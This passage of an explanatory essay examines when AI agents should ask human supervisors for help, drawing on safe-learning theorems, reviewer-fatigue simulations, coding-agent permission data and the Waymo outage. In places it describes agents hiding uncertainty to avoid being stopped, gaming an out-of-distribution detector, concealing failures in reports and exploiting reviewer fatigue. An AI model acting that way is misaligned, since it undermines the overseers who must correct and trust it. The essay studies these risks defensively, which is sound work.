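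Plaut also considers using a second AI system as the supervisor and objects that it may generalise badly too. This is a good reason not to rely on that system alone, but a supervisor that fails on different inputs from the agent would still catch some errors. The objection also applies to Plaut's own proposal, because the detector that decides when to ask may fail in new situations.

Fixed rules fall between checking everything and letting the agent choose when to ask. The shop's 200-euro cap, for example, sends large refunds to staff without anyone having to recognise an unfamiliar case. Requests from the agent are most useful for cases that fixed rules miss, such as the first parasol.

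Even these requests may become too numerous for the staff to handle. Plaut responds that people should not deploy agents they cannot partly supervise, at least where the stakes are high. He expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to deploy them anyway, so he also studies agents that have nobody to ask.

The conclusion also depends on the agent being able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar. In the proofs, this is an explicit mathematical assumption.

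### Heaven or Hell

Most theory of learning by trial and error measures an agent by its regret, which is the reward a reference policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. An algorithm succeeds if its average regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps $T$ grows.

Trial and error can meet this standard when mistakes are recoverable. Suppose one wording of a marketing email earns the shop an average of 1 euro per email and another earns nothing. The shop can send each version 100 times, losing about 100 euros in sales, and then use the better one. Over a million emails, the average loss is 0.01 cents per email.

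Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show how learning by trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent. The agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a state that gives 0, and the agent can't leave either state. With no other information, it can only guess, so its expected regret over $T$ steps is about $(T-1)/2$. The average regret per step therefore stays near one half however long the agent runs. Trying an action reveals where it leads, but by then the agent can no longer use the information.

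Most earlier work avoids the problem by assuming that someone resets the agent periodically, or that it can reach any state from any other. Some work compares the agent with the reference policy only from the states the agent has already reached. An agent trapped where every action is equally bad gets a perfect score by that measure, because the reference policy could do no better from there.

### Why access to a mentor is not enough

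An agent could avoid guessing by asking someone who knows which action is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call this person the mentor and use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm. At each step $t$, the agent observes an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, if none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding it throughout is the product of the payoffs, so regret is

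$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

If the mentor is always safe and the agent has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps, the agent avoids catastrophe with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, and its regret is 0.63. The aim is for total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as $T$ grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help should also approach zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

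The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $x'$ is another input and $L$ is a constant. If $L$ is 0.5 and two refund requests are 0.02 apart, copying the clerk's action from one to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 1 percentage point.

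Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the general problem unless the agent keeps asking for help. As the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so for any such algorithm there are environments where the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and $L = 1$. Local generalisation then limits the risk of a wrong action to 0.0025% on average. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and guesses in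 the rest, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. These small risks accumulate, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

### How an agent can become self-sufficient

The impossible cases require a mentor whose policy varies without any pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. It is sufficient for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the inputs can force on the best learner. Suppose a clerk approves every refund up to some unknown limit, and amounts run from 0.01 to 1,000 euros in whole cents. A learner that always assumes the middle of the remaining possible limits eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most 16. A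 finite VC dimension also suffices, provided the inputs are random enough that they cannot concentrate on a few points chosen to mislead the learner.

Given one of these conditions and local generalisation, the algorithm works as follows:

1. List candidate policies that include the mentor's or a close approximation, and give them equal weights.
2. For each new input, pick a candidate at random in proportion to its weight, and let it propose an action.
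3. Find the closest saved input for which the mentor took that same action. If it is farther away than a threshold, ask the mentor, do as the mentor does, and save the input with the answer.
4. If it is close enough, take the proposed action.
5. At a small random share of steps, ask the mentor regardless of distance, and lower the weight of the candidates that disagree.

Suppose a customer returns one of a parasol's two parts, and the refund agent's chosen candidate proposes a full refund. The closest saved case with a full refund is an umbrella at a distance of 0.4. This is above the threshold of 0.1, so the agent asks a clerk, who refunds half. If another customer returns one part the next day and the agent again proposes a full refund, it asks again, because it still has no nearby case in which a clerk gave a full refund. The agent keeps asking in this situation until the random questions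 have shifted the weights towards a half refund.

The random questions limit how many wrong actions the agent takes, while the distance check limits the harm from each. If the agent takes 200 wrong actions and each adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, the total is at most 0.2 percentage points. Plaut and colleagues choose a smaller distance threshold for longer runs, so the extra risk over the whole run approaches zero as $T$ grows. They prove that the share of steps on which the agent asks for help also approaches zero, because the available space has room for only so many inputs that are far apart.

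### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

An agent could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore extends the result to environments in which actions have lasting effects and the agent also has to earn rewards. Its regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[r_t^m - r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's reward at step $t$, $r_t^m$ is the reward the mentor would have earned at that step by acting alone from the start, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance events. The mentor and the agent start in the same place and then follow separate paths. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has a regret of $T - 1$, as it should. With access to the mentor, an agent that starts without experience avoids this by asking at the first step.

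The proof splits regret into two parts, one for reaching worse states than the mentor and one for taking worse actions in those states. The agent never observes the payoffs in the catastrophe problem, so the same behaviour meets the earlier guarantee for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving into particular states, and the guarantee then implies that the agent visits nearly the same states as the mentor. Average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero. Other researchers had already proved two guarantees of this kind, but only for a finite number of states, where an agent with enough time could ask about every one.

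"Approach zero" can take a very long time. The bounds on regret and on requests both grow roughly in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions used to describe a state. The table shows what this means for requests if we ignore constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Steps with a request, in a run of 1 million | Length of run needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
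| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ steps |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ steps |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ steps |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ steps |

Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, so for a language model agent the theorem allows requests at nearly every step. It gives only upper bounds, and an agent might need far fewer requests, especially if the states it meets vary in only a few ways. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with existing data could improve the bounds considerably. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and present it as support for the general approach of following an ordinary learning method and asking when a situation is unfamiliar.

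### An earlier theorem about pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already proved a related result without measuring distances between states. Their agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a level $\beta$, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It is more likely to ask the mentor when the mentor might earn much more reward than this policy, and it always asks if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

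The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has listed the event in advance or explained why it is bad. Let $E$ be such an event, for example emailing the whole customer database to a stranger. One of the models the agent considers is identical to the true world until $E$ happens, and then gives zero reward forever. Because $E$ has never happened, no past observation can be evidence against this model. As long as the model remains among those the agent takes into account, the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero, so the agent does something else or asks.

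The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true model, and $c_E$ is the initial probability of the version with $E$ relative to it. If both are 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can raise the probability of the true model to, say, 0.5, and then a $\beta$ of 0.999995 is enough.

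The theorem does not distinguish harmful new events from useful ones, so an agent this cautious may also leave the first parasol refund to the mentor. The calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models. Plaut and colleagues chose local generalisation partly to avoid this problem, since it requires only distances between states.

### Learning with nobody to ask

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor. At each step, the agent either follows a policy it learned earlier (commits) or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and gives no information about what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

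Two assumptions let the agent avoid the Heaven or Hell problem. Committing earns a positive reward at one fully familiar point, called the origin, and the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The agent can therefore expect situations near the origin to be fairly safe, and it can measure how far away each new situation is.

An agent needs some caution in this setting because, if the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, always committing at the first step gives infinite expected regret for some reward functions. But caution cannot help if every input is very far from the origin. Suppose all inputs are at distance $T$, where committing might always earn 1 or might lose about $LT$. An agent that never commits may miss a total reward of $T$, and an agent that tries it once may lose about $LT$, so regret can grow in proportion to $T$ either way.

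Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores a limited region around the origin. It divides the region into small cubes of side $w$ and commits in each cube until it has good evidence that doing so is harmful. It stops for good in a cube when

$$\hat{\mu} + \gamma + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the average reward so far in that cube, $\gamma$ is a margin for random error that shrinks with more attempts, and the last term allows for differences within the cube. Suppose the average is −0.6 and the last term is 0.1. After 10 attempts, $\gamma$ might be 0.67, so the sum is 0.17 and the agent continues. After 50 attempts with the same average, $\gamma$ is 0.3, so the sum is −0.2 and the agent abstains in that cube from then on. It always abstains outside the region.

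The radius of the region is $\ln T$, where $T$ is the planned number of steps, so it is 6.9 for 1,000 steps and 13.8 for a million. The region doesn't expand during a run, but Liaw and Plaut suggest that a future version could expand it around cubes where committing has proved beneficial. They prove that average regret approaches zero for independent inputs from any fixed distribution. Progress is again slow when the inputs have many dimensions, and the agent forgoes any reward available outside the region.

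Liaw and Plaut use "catastrophe" in a weaker sense than usual. With $L = 1$ and a million planned steps, the agent may accept a loss of almost 14 units in a single attempt, because that is small compared with what it could earn over the whole run. They acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every run length $T$, since a long enough run can make up for any loss. The theorem therefore suits financial losses better than deaths. It also assumes that abstaining is always safe, which is not true for a car in fast traffic.

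### Errors in measuring similarity

The mentor theorems assume the agent can measure exactly how close a new state is to the saved ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. With text, the measured distance may be far from the true one, because embeddings can miss differences that matter. If the measured distance is 0.05 and the true distance is 5, the theorem's limit on the harm from a wrong action is too low by a factor of 100.

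Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's policy class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are random. Researchers who drop local generalisation would therefore need another assumption in its place. Plaut suggests that agents might learn from close calls, such as nearly hitting another car. He notes that this fits poorly with measures of similarity, because a near miss and a crash may be almost identical situations even though only the crash is irreparable.

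### Unsound mentors

Regret compares the agent with its mentor, so low regret is reassuring only if the mentor is safe. A mentor with a 0.01% chance of catastrophe per decision has a 37% chance of avoiding one over 10,000 decisions, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues reply that anyone using AI in high-stakes settings should provide a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

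The mentor theorems also require the mentor to follow one fixed policy from a class that the algorithm knows. Two clerks who handle the same complaint differently would not count as one fixed policy, and nobody has written down a class of policies that contains a clerk's judgement. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to choose at random, but their agent's set of possible mentors must also include the real mentor.

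In all these theorems, the mentor chooses the action instead of approving the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that the mentor would never have carried out. A clerk who handles a case personally is therefore closer to what the theorems describe than one who clicks "approve" on the agent's proposal.

### Agents that hide their uncertainty

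Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent, one with goals of its own, would probably claim to be certain to avoid being stopped. He replies that asking for help is meant to be part of training, which may continue after deployment, and not a way to catch misaligned agents. Developers would design the agent to be uncertain about its true objective, which would give it a reason to ask, because the answers would help it learn that objective.

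This reply works for the agents in the theorems, whose algorithm makes them ask whenever a distance exceeds a threshold, but it is less convincing for a language model that learns to ask from examples. Plaut describes the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a distribution shift, in which an agent that behaved well under supervision may begin to misbehave. The habit of asking could fail in the same way, and it would have to generalise to situations that training did not cover.

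A shop could avoid relying on the model's honesty by computing an OOD score in separate software and pausing the agent when the score is high. The agent would still write some of the text the software examines, so it might learn to make unusual cases look ordinary. The detector would also have all the weaknesses it has with an honest agent. The shop would still need limits on what the agent can do, such as the cap on refunds.

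## The human who receives the request

Unlike the mentor in these proofs, a real reviewer can handle only a limited number of requests, needs time for each one and sometimes answers wrongly.

### One reviewer's capacity

If one person supervises 200 agents and each agent asks for help twice an hour, that person receives 400 requests an hour and has nine seconds for each. If a careful answer takes two minutes, one reviewer can give 30 an hour, so the 200 agents need at least 14 reviewers.

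Waiting times grow long before a reviewer reaches full capacity. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive independently and answer times vary widely, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a request is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\, s$$

where $s$ is the average time per answer and $\rho$ is the share of the reviewer's time that requests fill. With two-minute answers, a reviewer who gets 15 requests an hour starts on each after two minutes on average. At 27 an hour the wait is 18 minutes, and at 29 it is 58. A detector's false alarms therefore also delay the answers to requests that matter.

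### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse with each request. A guard gives every action of a coding agent a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action at review number $\ell$ is

$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, \ell - C)\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews before fatigue begins. With $C = 25$, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th and one in five from the 65th onwards.

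Turan applied this to 125 deliberately difficult actions and looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous ones through.

| Reviews before fatigue | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

All of these results come from simulation. Turan acknowledges that they follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which only a study with real reviewers could confirm. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, and two-thirds of the actions need approval or a block, far more than an ordinary agent would propose. These limitations make the 64% unsuitable as a setting for real systems.

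In the same model, an attacker can exploit fatigue. With $C = 25$ and a guard that escalates 88% of harmless actions, an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeds 40% of the time. If the guard escalates only 26% of harmless actions, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. A guard that escalates whatever looks unfamiliar may be especially vulnerable, because strange but harmless messages are easy to write. A fraudster could send the shop dozens of them before making the false claim.

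Reviewers may also disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three reviewer roles. It called 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. The role instructions partly caused this disagreement, but two human reviewers with different attitudes to risk could differ in the same way.

### Permission prompts in practice

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. That figure doesn't by itself show that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

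In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt partway through each session was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Performance fell with the number of prompts, as Turan assumed, but Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while about five in six of these testers missed the command even early in a session.

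The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to explain its decision to replace most approval prompts with a classifier that checks each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval requests but points out that it still misses 11%.

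Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just six of the 116 that the classifier missed.

A low catch rate also raises the risk level at which a request is worth its cost. If a reviewer catches a share $k$ of bad actions, the probability $p$ that an action is bad must exceed $c/(kL)$, where $c$ is the cost of a request and $L$ is the loss from a bad action. With a 5-euro request and a 1,000-euro error, that threshold is 0.5% for a perfect reviewer, 2.9% for one who catches 17% and 10% for one who catches 5%. This calculation ignores good actions that the reviewer wrongly rejects. A tired reviewer should therefore get fewer, riskier requests.

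People who get too many prompts may turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used a mode without permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An agent that constantly requests permission can therefore end up with less supervision than one that rarely does. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatically reviewed mode interrupt the user at all.

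Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude Code presented for approval. Some may only have preferred a different design. Still, people are probably more willing to read a plan, because it requires one substantial decision instead of dozens of small ones.

### Agents that stop and users who interrupt

Approval before each action is only one form of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by McCain and colleagues, found that people move away from it as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

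Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. A programmer can watch one agent closely, but someone who supervises 200 agents can't watch each of them that way.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The study lists these common reasons for stopping:

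| Reason the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In most of these cases, the agent needed information, a preference or permission that the user could supply. Unfamiliarity is not among the listed reasons, though an unfamiliar task may well create such needs. Claude itself classified the stops, and the study doesn't establish that the agent stopped at the right moments.

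Agents could send fewer requests by asking only before irreversible actions. These made up 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample of nearly a million from Anthropic's customers, again as classified by Claude. But if 200 agents each made 100 tool calls an hour, this rule would still produce 160 requests an hour, which would give one person about 22 seconds for each.

### Reviewers who lose practice

More staff and shorter shifts would reduce fatigue, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents also erodes the skills it requires. To judge an agent's work, a reviewer needs to know the task and follow what is happening. People who hand the task to an agent get less practice at both. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators of reliable machines are least prepared when the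 machine fails.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on earlier studies. In one, experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another reported weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Because the paper has no new experiments and much of its evidence concerns chatbots and older kinds of automation, the size of the effect on people who review agents all day is uncertain.

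They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. The shop's clerks could handle some ordinary refunds themselves to stay familiar with them. Another remedy is to estimate $k$ by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewer catches. The shop needs to plant a fair number of errors, since a clerk who catches 12 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance.

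### Requests that arrive together

If the 200 agents asked for help independently, they would make an average of 400 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of about 20, so 14 reviewers would seldom face a large surge.

Requests triggered by unfamiliarity are correlated. Copies of an agent use the same model, detector, threshold and reference data, so one change in the world is new to all of them at once. If the courier redesigns its tracking page overnight, every refund agent that opens the page in the morning may ask about it. Even if nothing else arrived, two hundred simultaneous requests would occupy 14 reviewers for about half an hour, or a single reviewer for almost seven hours.

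A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left some of Waymo's driverless taxis waiting for answers from remote workers. The cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over.

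City officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some of these may have had other causes, because traffic was gridlocked. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once. A shop should keep its urgent line separate from its agents' routine requests.

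The incident shows what happens when many copies of a system become uncertain for the same reason. It did not test out-of-distribution detection, because the cars already had a rule for dark signals. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, but a procedure that works in those may still fail when most of the fleet needs it at once.

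Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. One shared fact can replace many separate confirmations. A shop could similarly group requests that have a common cause and have one clerk answer them all. A wrong answer would affect every request in the group, so the clerk should try it on a few cases first.

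### Stopping, undoing and recovering

The Waymo incident also shows that an agent can do harm while it waits. One car stopped at a junction may be safe, but dozens can block a street. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that a system that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear them. The lane-keeping rules avoid part of this problem by requiring the car to keep driving while it waits for the driver.

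Stopping is a good choice for a refund agent that has only read the complaint, but not for one that has cancelled an order and still has to pay the refund.

The agent could instead undo its work. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts and pending records, from committed ones, such as payments and final submissions. They stress that a human's approval doesn't make an action easier to reverse. The refund agent could therefore prepare the cancellation and the refund as pending entries and submit both only after the clerk has answered. Undoing work is less useful once others have reacted to it, because a customer who has read an email still knows what it said.

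A third option is to switch to a different policy that steers back to safety. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained such a policy together with the monitor that activates it. Their guardrail, ReGuard, starts from a margin $\ell(s)$, which measures how far the state $s$ is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The value of the agent's current situation $z$ is

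$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t)$$

$V$ is the system's smallest margin from failure over time, under the policy $\pi$ that makes that margin largest. If $V$ is negative, no policy can prevent failure. The monitor applies the same calculation to each proposed action. If the action would leave a positive value, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses a different one.

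In one test, a shopping agent had to bring a cart of seven items worth $469.89 below a $50 budget at checkout, and it could remove only five items. An unprotected agent first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95, and could still have succeeded. It then removed a $14.47 item, which made the task impossible, although removing a cheap item looks harmless. The two cheapest items left cost $34.00 and $16.99, so even with two removals remaining, the agent could not get the total below $50.99. By checkout, it would have been too late to ask for help.

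ReGuard met the budget in seven of eight such tests, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small models met it in four or five. Eight tests are too few to rank the better systems.

The main experiment used a simulated car that had to steer around obstacles using only a text description of the scene. The table shows the results when each system steered throughout.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
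|---|---|---|
| Policy with exact knowledge of the scene | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, a 1-billion-parameter model | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Similar training, using a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a backup that took over from another driving agent only when its monitor raised an alarm. They compared it with a guard that stopped the car. The stopping guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the crash, an option a real car at speed does not have. Its cars reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones.

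Adding a separately trained recovery policy to the stopping guard barely helped. The guard's monitor had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step, and by then it was often too late to avoid one. ReGuard's monitor learned from outcomes over many steps, so it intervened while its recovery policy could still work. A monitor therefore needs to raise the alarm early enough for its particular fallback to succeed.

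ReGuard's monitor overestimated the system's ability to recover. It classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which the recovery policy failed. Training also requires a fixed definition of failure and a simulator that reliably reports when harm occurs. Both exist for tasks like staying within a shopping budget, but a simulator of angry customers would be harder to trust. A recovery policy trained in such a simulator might also fail in the unfamiliar situations that trigger it.

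### What a request should contain

A reviewer who sees only an agent's summary and an "approve" button has little chance of judging better than the agent. People improve a decision when they have information or authority that the agent lacks, or when they can check the evidence themselves. Safin and Balta warn that requests that are too vague or too frequent erode trust in the system.

For the first parasol, the refund agent might write that the customer has returned the base but not the canopy, that the shop has no separate price for each part, and that the options are a full refund of 60 euros, a partial refund or no refund. It should add that it has paid nothing yet, that the customer expects a reply by five o'clock, and that the refund will stay pending if nobody answers. The clerk can see from this that the agent needs a price rather than permission, and can pass the request to whoever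 knows it.

The request should include the customer's original message and the order record. Ordinary software should fill in the amount and the proposed tool call, because the agent's account may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports, and they recommend comparing such reports with the raw logs.

Software should also set the priority of a request, based on the deadline and the possible loss. In another test by Pandya and colleagues, ReGuard advised a language model simulating a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent. ReGuard's advice included phrases such as "steer RIGHT immediately", and the share of successful drives rose from 26% to 42%. The experimenters had supplied the correct direction, but an agent could recommend a wrong one just as urgently.

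People tend to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest recording the reviewer's decision before showing the agent's. If this doubled the time per request to four minutes, each clerk could answer only 15 an hour, so the shop might reserve this step for large payments that can't be reversed. Some clerks may also resent the extra step, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.
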